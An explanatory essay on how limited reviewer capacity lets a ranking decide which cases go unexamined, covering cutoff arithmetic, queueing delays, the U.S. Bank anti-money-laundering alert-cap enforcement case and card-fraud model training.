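# When reviewers see only the top of a ranked queue: how limited review capacity lets the ranking decide

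## How a limit on review turns a ranking into a decision

Many organisations receive more cases than their staff can examine. These cases may be suspicious payments at a bank, posts on a social media platform, reports to a child welfare hotline or tax returns. Often, a computer program scores each case, usually by estimating how likely it is to be harmful or fraudulent, and sorts the cases by score into a ranked queue. Staff then work through the queue from the top until their time runs out. The number of cases they can examine in a given period is their review capacity, written k, and the place in the queue below which they review nothing is the cutoff.

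When reviewers read only the top of a ranked queue, the ranking alone determines the outcome for cases below the cutoff, because no one reads them. The organisation can still truthfully say that a person makes every decision to act, since reviewers read the cases at the top and are free to reject them. How much the ranking determines depends on a few quantities, which are related by simple arithmetic.

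### The arithmetic of the cutoff

The organisation acts on a case only if the case ranks within the top k and the reviewer who reads it then says yes. A reviewer's skill, care and independence affect only the second condition, so they cannot help a case that ranks even one place below the cutoff.

Two standard measures describe how well the ranking fills the k places. Precision at k is the share of the k reviewed cases that are of the kind sought. Recall at k is the share of all cases of that kind that fall within the k reviewed. The reviewers add a third number, their detection rate, which is the share of the harmful cases put in front of them that they recognise as harmful. The result for the whole system is a product:

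share of harmful cases found = recall at k × detection rate

Even a perfect ranking can put at most k harmful cases in the top k places, so recall at k cannot exceed k divided by the total number of harmful cases.

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 cases a day, of which 200 are harmful, and its staff can review 300. The ranking puts 120 of the harmful cases in the top 300, so precision at k is 40% and recall at k is 60%. Reviewers who catch 90% of the harmful cases they see find 108. Even perfect reviewers would find only 120, because no one sees the other 80. Training reviewers could therefore recover at most 12 more harmful cases a day, even if the platform spent its whole improvement budget on it.

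If the volume doubles and the staff stays the same, about twice as many cases outrank any given case. A case that would have ranked 250th falls to about 500th and drops out of review, even though its score hasn't changed. The top 300 are now cases that would have ranked in roughly the top 150 on an ordinary day. Suppose 75 of the ordinary day's top 150 were harmful, which is plausible because harmful cases tend to cluster near the top. The two days then compare as follows.

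| | Ordinary day | Volume doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful cases | 200 | 400 |
| Reviews (k) | 300 | 300 |
| Harmful cases in the top 300 | 120 | 150 |
| Precision at k | 40% | 50% |
| Recall at k | 60% | 37.5% |
| Harmful cases that nobody sees | 80 | 250 |

The reviewers' precision, or hit rate, rose on the same day that the number of unseen harmful cases more than tripled. A manager who watches only the hit rate will record that day as an improvement.

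Real data show the same trade-off between precision and recall. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* reports a test of a model that predicts which students will withdraw from a course. Alerting staff to the top 10% of 4,359 student records gave a precision of 83.4% and a recall of 31.8%. Alerting them to the top 30% lowered precision to 55.4% and raised recall to 63.4%. These figures imply that about 1,140 students withdrew, so even a perfect ranking would have reached only about 38% of them with 435 alerts. The model came within about six points of that maximum, which means that the limit on alerts accounts for most of the students it missed.

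A programme can spend money on better prediction or on screening more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses a mathematical model to compare small gains in predictive accuracy with small gains in screening capacity. In the model, adding capacity does a great deal of good when capacity is very small. Expanding it is generally the better choice at least until there are enough places for everyone in need, at which point recall could in principle reach 100%. Better prediction matters more when the predictor is poor, or when capacity and accuracy are both already high.

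### Fixed caps and risk thresholds

An organisation can set the cutoff as a fixed cap or a risk threshold. Under a fixed cap, staff review a set number of the highest-scoring cases, such as the top 300, whatever their scores. Under a risk threshold, they review every case above a set score, such as 0.7, however many there are. On a day when twice as many cases arrive, staff under a fixed cap still do 300 reviews, so a case needs a higher score to be reviewed. Under a risk threshold, the required score stays the same, but the organisation needs enough staff for about twice as many reviews.

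Under a fixed cap, the size of a score affects the outcome only through the order. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) studies language models that solve mathematics problems and then assess their own answers. A fixed number of answers with the lowest confidence scores go to review, and a random draw settles ties at the cutoff. Any transformation of the scores that preserves their order, such as halving or squaring every score, therefore gives the same selection.

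So a score under a fixed cap need not be meaningful as a probability. The score alone also doesn't determine whether a case will be reviewed. A case that scores 30 out of 100 can be reviewed on a quiet day but not on a busy one, and if two cases tie at the cutoff, one may be reviewed and the other not.

AUROC, the most common measure of a ranking's quality, is also a poor guide when review capacity is limited. It is the probability that the ranking puts a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given share of errors, AUROC is a linear function of recall averaged over every possible review budget, from 0% to 100%. A budget of 80%, which hardly anyone has, counts as much as a budget of 5%, so two rankings with similar AUROCs can perform differently at a small budget. Their experiments compared a model's own stated confidence with a probe,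 a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For the model Qwen2.5 on a set of school mathematics problems, AUROC was 0.873 for stated confidence and 0.858 for the probe, a difference within statistical noise. But when only 5% of answers went to review, the probe's ranking caught 40.2% of the errors and stated confidence caught 30.8%.

In another of their results, Llama 3.1 got 49.4% of its answers wrong on a harder set of problems. With 5% of answers reviewed, even a perfect ranking could have sent only about a tenth of those errors to review. The probe sent 10.1%, which matches that maximum to within rounding. Nearly every answer it sent to review was wrong, but about nine in ten errors still went unchecked.

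Gulati and Wunder also give an identity for the errors left behind:

error rate among unreviewed cases = overall error rate × (1 − recall at k) ÷ (1 − share reviewed)

In the invented example, the harmful share of unreviewed items is 2% × 0.4 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.8%. The platform could truthfully announce that more than 99% of what it does not review is harmless while missing 40% of the harmful cases.

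In practice, a risk threshold often works as a fixed cap on the number of cases reviewed. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of software that identifies patients for palliative care, based its threshold on the share of patients for whom the researchers wanted alerts, as a stand-in for the resources the alerts would use, rather than on what doctors and patients would prefer. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review of software that warns of life-threatening infection, recommends that hospitals consider intensive-care beds and staffing as well as the model's accuracy when they choose thresholds. This seems sensible, because an alarm that no nurse has time to answer helps no patient, and frequent false alarms teach staff to ignore the rest. But the resulting threshold looks like a medical judgement about how much risk is acceptable, when it partly reflects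 how many staff are available. If an organisation resets the threshold to keep the workload level when the number of cases changes, it is using a fixed cap.

### The default outcome

When nobody reviews a case, it gets a default outcome, such as a post staying up, a payment going through, or an agency opening no inquiry. The organisation may never have thought of this default as a choice, since it often amounts to doing nothing, but it determines who bears the consequences of an error.

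The invented platform leaves 9,700 cases unreviewed each day, 80 of them harmful. If it lets unreviewed cases through by default, it makes 80 mistakes, which hurt the victims of those cases. If it instead blocks each case until a person clears it, with the same scores, reviewers and cutoff, it makes 9,620 mistakes, which affect people who did nothing wrong. When harmful cases are rare, organisations therefore have a strong incentive to let unreviewed cases through. The people harmed as a result may never learn that a program scored their case and ranked it too low for review.

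The default can differ from case to case. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform whose software estimates the expected harm of each new post. Without human review, the platform removes a post if the estimate implies that keeping it would do more harm than good, and otherwise keeps it. The paper describes existing systems as using two thresholds: the software removes posts above the upper one, keeps posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. The reasoning is that human review is most useful where the software is most likely to be wrong, which is near the border between keeping and removing if all posts are equally unpredictable. Lykouris and Weng write that "the AI model directly determines which posts will be reviewed by humans", and in such a system this applies at both ends of the scale. The riskiest posts are removed by default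 without review, so mistakes there harm the people who wrote them.

They also argue that the posts most in need of review are often away from the cutoff. Some kinds of post vary so much that the software's average estimate is a poor guide to any single one. A post of that kind may need a reviewer more than a borderline post of a predictable kind.

### Capacity against volume

The value of k depends on staff time. Naito (2026) writes in *Flow-by-Flow* that when institutions have to review whatever people submit, as patent offices, courts and scientific journals do, the number of submissions multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. The coverage ratio is the time available divided by the time needed to review everything. If each review on the invented platform takes ten minutes, 300 reviews take 50 hours and reviewing everything would take about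 1,667 hours, so the coverage ratio is 0.03.

When the ratio is below one, some items go unreviewed or reviewers give each item less attention than it needs. The second possibility complicates the arithmetic above because k and the detection rate are then not independent. Suppose the platform halves the time per review and so doubles k to 600, and that the extra 300 places bring 30 more harmful cases within reach. If hurried reviewers now recognise 70% of harmful cases instead of 90%, they find 105 out of 150, down from 108 out of 120. Naito cites evidence of a similar effect in patent examination. When promotions cut the hours that examiners get per application, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. An organisation that reports a larger k therefore also needs to report its detection rate to show whether its reviewers find more harmful cases.

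Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if volume keeps growing. If volume grows by 30% a year and staffing is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers raises the coverage ratio, but it falls back to its starting level after 2.6 years (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1.3). At that rate, growth cancels even a permanent 95% cut in the load after 11.4 years. The long-run result changes only if the growth rate itself changes or staffing grows just as fast. Naito presents this as theory, and its central constraint is an uncalibrated hypothesis. The theory also assumes that growth continues at a compound rate, which is not true of many kinds of case. Reports to a child welfare hotline, for example, do not double every few years because software got cheaper. Where submissions do multiply that way, Naito's conclusion that the institution will have to ration review, either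 under stated rules or through delay and thinner scrutiny, seems hard to escape.

### Cases that wait until they expire

Rationing through delay produces a cutoff that appears in no written rule. The software always offers the next free reviewer the highest-ranked open case. Lower-ranked cases haven't been rejected and are formally still waiting, but if new high-ranked cases arrive fast enough, reviewers never reach the lower ones.

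Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, use queueing theory to analyse how long patients in fixed priority classes wait for a single server, such as a doctor. With three classes of nearly equal size and work arriving at 99.9% of capacity, the lowest class waits far longer than the others. By their formula, the average time from arrival to the end of treatment is about 2.5 times the average treatment time for the top class, 5.5 times for the middle class and 3,000 times for the lowest. Once arrivals exceed capacity, the two upper queues stay short and the entire shortage falls on the lowest class, whose queue grows for as long as the overload lasts.

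The standard remedy is to raise a case's priority the longer it waits, so that every case eventually reaches the front. Oz and colleagues show that this works while capacity is adequate. When there are more cases than staff can handle, it makes every class, including the most urgent, wait longer and longer. They therefore recommend keeping the lowest class strictly last at such times, which is surely right for an emergency department. Leaving the people at the bottom of a queue to wait indefinitely can be the best use of scarce staff, but it is still a decision about them, and it depends on the classes being correct. A triage nurse has at least looked at the patient before assigning a class, while a low-ranked case in a ranked queue has only been given a score.

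When reviewers are near capacity, a little more work can cause much longer delays. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan its moderation work. In one illustration, a team with 1,660 reviewer hours available takes on an extra queue, which raises its workload by about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. The average time from a job's arrival to a decision rises about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The paper also notes that a strict ranking of queues can easily leave one of them "starved" when its reviewers are also eligible for a higher-priority queue. Its alternative is to guarantee each queue a share of the assignments, such as 40%, whatever its rank. In the simulation, strict ranking prevented more harm per hour at low staffing, but the guaranteed share did better once there were more reviewers.

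A long wait matters most when a case has a limited life. Lykouris and Weng give every post a lifetime after which nobody views it, so a later review prevents nothing. Fixed thresholds send too many posts to review when volume surges or staff are absent, and leave reviewers short of useful work when volume is low. Lykouris and Weng instead propose a rule that depends on the current queue. It admits a post only if the expected harm from leaving it to the software exceeds the delay that admitting it would cause to others. They prove that if a policy relies on the software alone or on human review alone, its average loss, measured against the best that the available staff could do, grows at least in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post. Under their rule, the loss grows with the square root of that lifetime. Their guarantee makes the generous assumption that a human reviewer always sees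 a post's true harm.

Instant payments give reviewers the least time to act. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in these payments and the analysts who investigate alerts, which are transactions that monitoring software flags. One of its rules raises the score threshold for alerts to fit the analysts' capacity. Heavy noise in the scores pushed the threshold to its maximum of 0.999, and the software sent every payment above that score to the analysts regardless of the queue. As a result, 99% of the alerts expired, and analysts caught at most 0.5% of the victims' money before the payments settled. A version of the rule that used ranks instead of probabilities tolerated more noise before it also failed, with 87% of alerts expiring.

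Another rule in the simulation refused the highest-scoring payments without waiting for an analyst. With moderately degraded scores, it lost less than the capacity-aware rule. With the heaviest noise, it refused about 423,000 legitimate payments, at a cost of about 24 million reais. These results are simulated, and the noise was far beyond what a bank would tolerate for long. Still, one would expect the default outcome to affect who is harmed, because fraud victims lose their money when alerts expire, while automatic refusals can block honest customers' payments.

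### Which cases fall below the cutoff

Recall measures how many harmful cases went unreviewed, but not what kind they were. The unreviewed cases could be a representative sample of all harmful cases, or they could consistently be of one kind.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) show this in an experiment in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They took 120 facts from two public datasets, one of questions about financial reports and one of scientific claims, and produced 720 answers from them, half correct and half wrong. The wrong answers contained five types of planted error, such as numeric errors, which change a figure, and scope distortions, which stretch a claim beyond the evidence. Review capacity was 20%, or 144 answers, so even a perfect ranking could put only 144 of the 360 wrong answers under review, a recall of 40%.

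The study compared two ways of ordering the queue. The first ranked answers by the estimated risk of being wrong. The second multiplied that risk by how easily a reviewer could correct the error from the available evidence and by how serious the error type was. Their recall was almost the same, at 39.5% and 40%, but the first ranking put about 43 errors with a definite correction in front of reviewers, and the second about 102. However, when errors were weighted by seriousness, the second ranking left more error behind, at 66.8% of the total compared with 54.9% for the first.

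For the second ranking, Park and colleagues break one run down by type of error. Reviewers would have received 56 of the 60 numeric errors, 30 of the 60 answers that reversed a direction (a rise given as a fall), 45 of the 120 with a mismatched conclusion and 13 of the 60 with an unsupported addition. These add up to 144, the total number of reviews, so every reviewed answer would have been wrong. No queue of that length could have had higher precision or recall, yet reviewers would have received none of the 60 scope distortions.

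The formula partly explains this. Park and colleagues had given scope distortions a correctability of 0.09, against 1.00 for numeric errors, because the evidence can show that a claim goes too far without showing what the right claim would be. Someone who disagreed with that weight could have changed it, and a different set of errors would have gone unseen. But the weight doesn't fully explain the result. In a smaller trial with 200 answers, the queue ranked answers only by a language model's risk estimates. It again included every numeric error and no scope distortions, presumably because a wrong number is easier to spot than an overstatement.

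The experiment used machine-written answers with planted errors and no human reviewers, so it doesn't estimate how often a bank, platform, welfare agency or army misses a whole category of case. It does show that the usual measures can look perfect while a ranking hides such a category. Reviewers of those 144 answers would have found an error every time and had no reason to suspect that scope distortions existed. To find out, an organisation would have to review a sample of cases from below the cutoff, called below-threshold testing, or audit some cases at random. Otherwise it has selective labels, meaning records of the true answer only for the cases its ranking selected for review.

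## U.S. Bank: money-laundering alerts capped to match staff

U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States, spent years investigating only as many suspicious customers as a small team could handle. It set a fixed cap on alerts, tested what the cap made it miss, and then stopped testing. Its regulator later made it review old transactions, so there is unusually good evidence about what fell below the cutoff.

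Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks must monitor transactions and file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they have reason to suspect a crime involving at least $5,000. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and law enforcement agencies use them to open cases and trace money. A SAR doesn't block a payment. If nobody at the bank looks at a suspicious customer, by default the money moves and the authorities receive no report.

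Three documents from the bank's February 2018 settlement with the authorities describe its conduct: FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) and *Statement of Facts*. The complaint contains allegations, but the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted the Statement of Facts as accurate.

### How the bank selected customers

From 2004 to 2014, the bank monitored transactions with a commercial system called SearchSpace, on which it ran two tools. The first, Security Blanket, ran monthly. It scored each event on an account by how unusual it was for that customer, then added up the scores for each account or customer. The highest totals became alerts, up to a monthly limit. An investigator examined each alert and decided whether the bank should file a SAR.

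Adding up each customer's transaction scores can rank a customer with many slightly odd transactions above one with a single very odd transaction. In an invented example, a customer with forty transactions that score 3 each has a total of 120 and outranks a customer with one transaction that scores 90.

On the vendor's advice, the bank used a fixed cap rather than a risk threshold. It cut the cap from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. According to the Statement of Facts, staff usually justified the cuts as a way to free investigators for the second tool, which was more likely to find suspicious activity.

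This second tool, Queries, had 22 rules that searched for particular signs of suspicious activity. Most of the rules produced few alerts, and investigators reviewed every alert from those rules. But the bank also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts, even though the cuts were supposed to benefit this tool. For several Queries about wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate through a process they called "triage". In June 2013, these transfers produced alerts on more than 57,000 customers, some of them possibly duplicates. Investigators reviewed fewer than 100, or less than 0.2%.

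The bank also barred Queries from producing another alert for an account within 90 days of the last one, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. Such a rule saves investigators from looking at the same behaviour twice, but it hides accounts because they have recently looked suspicious, and raising the caps would not have revealed them. FinCEN reports that a review of only three Queries found the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts, meaning alerts on activity for which the bank's consultant could find no reasonable explanation.

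### Limits set by staffing

For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. An employee wrote in internal notes that the number of Query alerts the investigators reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and called this "a risk item".

In December 2009, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme sent the chief compliance officer a memo projecting that the bank would file 47% more SARs that year than in 2007 and receive 123% more inquiries from law enforcement. Staff had grown by 15.6%, and he described them as "stretched dangerously thin". He got no reply and sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

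The staff shortage also kept out cases that had nothing to do with the software's scores. In July 2010, employees proposed a database to track subpoenas and other legal papers about customers. They expected it to add 340 alerts a month. A grand jury subpoena is an obvious reason to look at a customer's account, but the same officer said the extra alerts were not practical "UNTIL the staff is there to work them", and the bank did not adopt the proposal then.

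A new officer took over in 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed limit on Security Blanket. In February 2013, staff replaced it with score thresholds set to reproduce the old limit of 500, so the size of the team still determined the thresholds. The number of alerts then ranged from 380 to 610 a month. The caps on Queries remained until 2014.

### Below-threshold testing

From at least 2007, the bank tested whether its limits on Queries were too strict. Staff took a small sample of the items that had just missed the limit. In 2009, they did this every month, using items less than 10% outside the limit. Investigators reviewed the sample as they would ordinary alerts, and staff calculated the share that led to a suspicious activity report. A high share meant that the bank was leaving out cases worth investigating and should move the limit.

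A large share of the tested items just below the threshold led to SARs. By October 2009, staff had tested 47 items that year and filed SARs on 17 of them, or 36%, though the December 2009 memo gives the figure as 26%. If the 47 were a random sample of items just below the threshold, the true share was probably between about 24% and 50%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that SAR rates for the four Queries tested had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year.

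Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to investigate more alerts but didn't have the staff. In April 2012, the bank instead stopped the tests, mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it couldn't investigate. The committee gave a different reason in its minutes, which U.S. Bancorp later admitted was a pretext. It claimed that most suspicious customers below the threshold would eventually rise above it and be reviewed anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample in which fewer than half of the customers had moved above the threshold, and it ignored the delay for those who had.

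Below-threshold testing has limits even when a bank acts on the results. A sample from just under the cutoff provides little evidence about cases much further down. U.S. Bank's routine tests also covered only four Queries and could not measure what the 90-day rule hid. A random audit, like those some tax agencies use, would have drawn cases from the whole queue.

The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could have found the problem earlier. It had repeatedly warned bank officials not to fit monitoring to the size of the staff. In 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents with monthly alert targets and some test results. But officials did not disclose that staffing determined the limits, even when examiners asked how the bank managed its alerts. The employee who wrote the committee's minutes left out the real reason for ending the tests, partly because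 he knew the OCC could ask to see the minutes.

Independent validation of SearchSpace might also have exposed the caps. The OCC had recommended it since 2008, but the system's manager wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it. In 2013, new compliance officers prepared a presentation for the chief executive, and the former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, removed the references to alert caps. The OCC found evidence of the caps in early 2014, through a new examiner who had worked at the bank.

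### How much the caps hid

In October 2015, the bank agreed to an OCC order under which it carried out a "look-back", reanalysing transactions from the six months before it fixed each of its faulty practices, including the caps. This produced 24,179 further alerts. The bank filed 2,121 late SARs, or 8.8 for every 100 alerts, on transactions worth about $719 million.

These figures cover only part of the problem, because the bank had capped alerts for at least five years. FinCEN concluded that a longer look-back would have found many more unreported cases.

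An outside consultant had already estimated the effect of the cuts to Security Blanket. The complaint includes the result: if the bank had kept the monthly limit at 1,000 from April 2006 to December 2008, instead of reducing it to 500, it would have filed 561 more SARs. That period is 33 months long, and the higher limit would have allowed at most 500 more alerts a month:

33 × 500 = 16,500 extra alerts

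561 ÷ 16,500 = 3.4%

If the bank had lowered the limit in stages, it would have generated fewer than 16,500 extra alerts, so the yield would have been somewhat higher, though still far below the yields from the samples.

| Cases examined | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Query items just below the threshold, 2009 | 47 | 36% led to a SAR |
| Items just below the threshold on four Queries, 2010–11 | not given | 30% to 80% led to a SAR |
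| Query accounts below the limits, 2013 | 68 | 38% "productive or potentially productive" |
| Security Blanket accounts below the limits | 97 | 22% "productive or potentially productive" |
| All look-back alerts | 24,179 | 2,121 SARs (8.8%) |
| Estimated extra Security Blanket alerts, 2006–08 | up to 16,500 | 561 SARs (3.4%) |

Some of this gap arises because the two figures cover different parts of the queue. The bank tested cases just below the limit, with almost the same scores as cases that investigators did review. The consultant's estimate covers the 501st to the 1,000th place. Suspicious cases become less common further down the queue, so the average across those 500 places is lower than the share in the first few.

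Alerts from Queries, the tool the bank tested, had also historically led to more SARs than alerts from Security Blanket. This can't be the whole explanation, because the consultant found that 22% of a sample of Security Blanket accounts were productive or potentially productive. But that label is a looser standard than an actual SAR, which probably explains much of the remaining difference.

It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 50% average from the bank's tests to every alert it suppressed. But the high yields are the right evidence for deciding whether to investigate the next few cases on a Query. If three to eight of every ten such cases lead to a SAR, the cutoff is in the wrong place.

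### Where the two documents differ

FinCEN and the Justice Department published their accounts on the same day, but several of the figures don't match.

| | FinCEN | U.S. Department of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators in 2012 | 30 | 32 |
| SAR rate in below-threshold tests | 50% on average | 30% to 80% |
| Productive alerts lost to the 90-day rule | about 6,888 | as many as 6,000 |
| Late SARs: high-risk customers | 162 | 136 |
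| Late SARs: alert caps and Queries | 987 + 541 | 987 |
| Late SARs: money transfers | 431 | 431 |
| Sum of these items | 2,121 | 1,554 |
| Total stated | 2,121 | 2,121 |

The test results are compatible, since averages ranging from 30% to 80% across four Queries can have an overall average of 50%. The two figures for the 90-day rule appear to come from the same review of three Queries, and the lower one may be rounded.

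The late suspicious activity reports (SARs) itemized in the Justice Department's complaint add up to 567 fewer than the complaint's total. FinCEN's list accounts for the difference. It includes 541 reports from a separate look-back on Queries and 26 more on high-risk customers, for whom FinCEN counted two periods and the Justice Department one. FinCEN lists the 541 under alert caps, but they concern September 2015 to February 2016, after the bank had lifted its caps. The caps account for 72% of the late reports if the 541 are included and 47% if they are not. Even the 47% includes some reports that resulted from the Queries' wider coverage.

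### The penalties

FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million. The Justice Department charged U.S. Bancorp with two felony violations of the Bank Secrecy Act and agreed to defer prosecution in return for $528 million and continued reforms. The OCC imposed a $75 million penalty, and the Federal Reserve imposed one of $15 million.

These amounts overlap because the authorities credited some payments against others. According to the case summary *Enforcement Action*, the $528 million consisted of a $453 million forfeiture and the $75 million for the OCC. FinCEN required the bank to pay only $70 million of its penalty on top of that. The Federal Reserve's $15 million brings the total to $613 million, the figure the law firm Paul, Weiss gives in *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018).

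The caps were only one reason for the penalties. The criminal case also concerned Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday lending business and moved most of its more than $2 billion in revenue through U.S. Bank. In April 2011, the software produced an alert above the cutoff on an account linked to his brother. An analyst sent questions to the branch, where an employee was reluctant to contact such a valuable customer. As the 30-day deadline approached, the analyst closed the alert without filing a SAR or waiting for answers.

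In March 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and he had received internal memos about the staff shortage. It was FinCEN's first penalty on a bank compliance officer (Paul, Weiss, *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*, 2020).

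### The case for a cap

The bank had some reason to cap alerts, since most don't lead to a SAR. Even in the look-back, there were about 11 alerts for every SAR, and the consultant's estimate implies about 29 further Security Blanket alerts for each additional SAR. A SAR reports only a suspicion, and many suspicions turn out to be wrong. If the bank had lifted the caps without hiring anyone, its 30 investigators would have had less time for each case and might have missed more suspicious activity in the cases they reviewed.

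It also made sense to move staff from Security Blanket to Queries if Queries found more. With a fixed number of investigators, a bank does best when the last case reviewed from each tool is about equally likely to be worth reporting. The figures suggest that U.S. Bank should have moved even more staff to Queries, where the last cases reviewed were more likely to be worth reporting.

The authorities said that the number of investigators should not have been fixed. Under federal examiners' guidance, banks had to provide the money and staff that their risks required. A bank could set thresholds and leave cases below them unreviewed, but it had to choose and test those thresholds according to risk. If they produced too many alerts for the staff, it had to hire more people. FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, said that U.S. Bank had manipulated its software to cap alerts "rather than to increase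 capacity". FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered caps based on staffing reckless, and reckless disregard is enough for a "willful" violation in a civil case.

This answer is persuasive for the Queries, where the bank knew that a large share of the next cases deserved a SAR. Its application to a yield of 3.4% is less clear. Neither FinCEN nor the Justice Department named a yield at which a bank could reasonably stop, and a risk threshold also leaves some crimes unexamined. But U.S. Bank could not easily defend its cutoff, because it had ended the tests that could have supported it. The bank could also afford more staff. By 2018 it had spent more than $200 million on improvements and had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

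TD Bank's guilty plea in October 2024 involved a similar budget problem, but the gap was in which transactions the bank monitored. US prosecutors said that managers kept costs flat from year to year, under a "flat cost paradigm", while the bank's risks grew. From January 2018 to April 2024, its automated monitoring excluded 92% of transaction volume, including all domestic automated clearing house transfers and most cheques. TD Bank agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion.

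Those transactions never entered a ranked queue, so below-threshold testing would not have found them. U.S. Bank had a smaller gap of this kind. It handled $582 million in Western Union transfers in 2012, and about half of the transactions came from non-customers, whom SearchSpace did not monitor. Some employees reported suspicious transfers on internal forms, but the anti-money-laundering department did not start investigating them until June 2013.

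### US rules and proposals in 2025 and 2026

US policy has since moved towards letting banks spend less effort on low risks. In April 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for a focus on national security and higher-risk areas. He wanted the rules to "explicitly permit financial institutions to de-prioritize lower risks" (quoted in Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program*, 2026). In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities. FinCEN also accepts that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

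FinCEN's proposal would not let banks reduce monitoring simply because they are short of staff. It separates a programme's design from its operation, and FinCEN's examples of a material failure include "consistently failing to execute internal controls because of resource inadequacy", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Independent testers would have to assess whether a bank had given its programme enough resources for its risks. Examiners would still check whether a bank's allocation of resources was consistent with a reasonable risk assessment, according to Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026).

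Under the proposal, regulators would reserve significant enforcement action over a programme's operation for serious or systemic failures. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) points out that this limit would not apply to faults in how a bank establishes its programme. A staffing-based cap could arguably count as either kind of fault. It is part of the design if the bank builds it into the software, and an operational failure if the bank has adequate thresholds but too few people to review the alerts.

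Three other banking regulators issued matching proposals in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve did so in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described all of them as proposals, so the older requirement to match resources to risk remained in force. If FinCEN adopts its version unchanged, the rule will take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it. A bank could then more easily defend a cutoff by arguing that the cases below it are low risk. But it would need evidence, and at U.S. Bank the accounts just below the cutoff had turned out not to be low risk.

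## Card fraud: learning only from the alerts that were investigated

Companies that process card payments are as short of investigators as U.S. Bank's money-laundering team was. They also use the investigators' findings to retrain the model that ranks the next day's payments, so the cutoff limits both which cases investigators see and what the model can learn.

### The daily cycle

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues gave an early formal description of this cycle, based on the system their industrial partner used. A payment request first goes through automatic checks of the PIN, the balance and the card's status, and then through fixed rules that refuse obvious frauds. The system authorises everything that passes. A statistical model scores the payment only after it is authorised, partly by comparing it with the customer's usual spending.

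The highest-scoring payments become alerts. Investigators call the cardholders, and if a payment is fraudulent they block the card immediately. Since the system has already authorised the payment, blocking the card mainly prevents further fraud. If nobody checks a payment, by default it stands and the card keeps working. Even alerts may not be checked right away. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) gives the usual delay as a few minutes to several days, depending on the alert's risk level.

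The investigators label each payment they check as fraudulent or genuine, and the company usually retrains the model on these labels at the end of the day. Labels for other payments take much longer. Some customers notice a payment they didn't make and dispute it, perhaps weeks later. After a set period, such as a month, the company assumes that every undisputed payment was genuine. Some of these are frauds that both the system and the customer missed.

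### Training on two kinds of label

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested their approach on 76.6 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They describe the period as three years, but the data cover 432 days between September 2013 and May 2015, with a gap. The payments averaged about 177,000 a day. In agreement with their partner, they assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

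They argue that the best measure for such a system is precision at k, counted in cards because one call to a customer can settle several payments. But if k is 100 and only 50 cards are fraudulent that day, even a perfect ranking scores only 50%, so they also divide the result by the best achievable score. Finding 40 of those 50 cards gives a precision of 40% and a normalised score of 80%, which on such a day is the same as recall at k. The company can calculate the normalised score only after customers have had time to report the frauds it missed.

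The investigators' labels are recent and include many frauds, but they cover few payments, all from cards that the model selected. The delayed labels cover almost every payment but are out of date. If a company pools the two, the delayed labels are so numerous that the investigators' labels have little influence. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained a separate model on each kind and averaged the two fraud estimates. In their main experiment, delayed labels arrived after seven days. One model learned from 15 days of investigators' labels, and the other from eight days of delayed labels.

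| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2013–14 | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2014–15 | AUROC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, averaged | 35 | 37 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 32 | 0.87 |
| Every payment from the past week | 25 | 30 | 0.96 |
| Both kinds, pooled | 22 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 21 | 25 | 0.94 |

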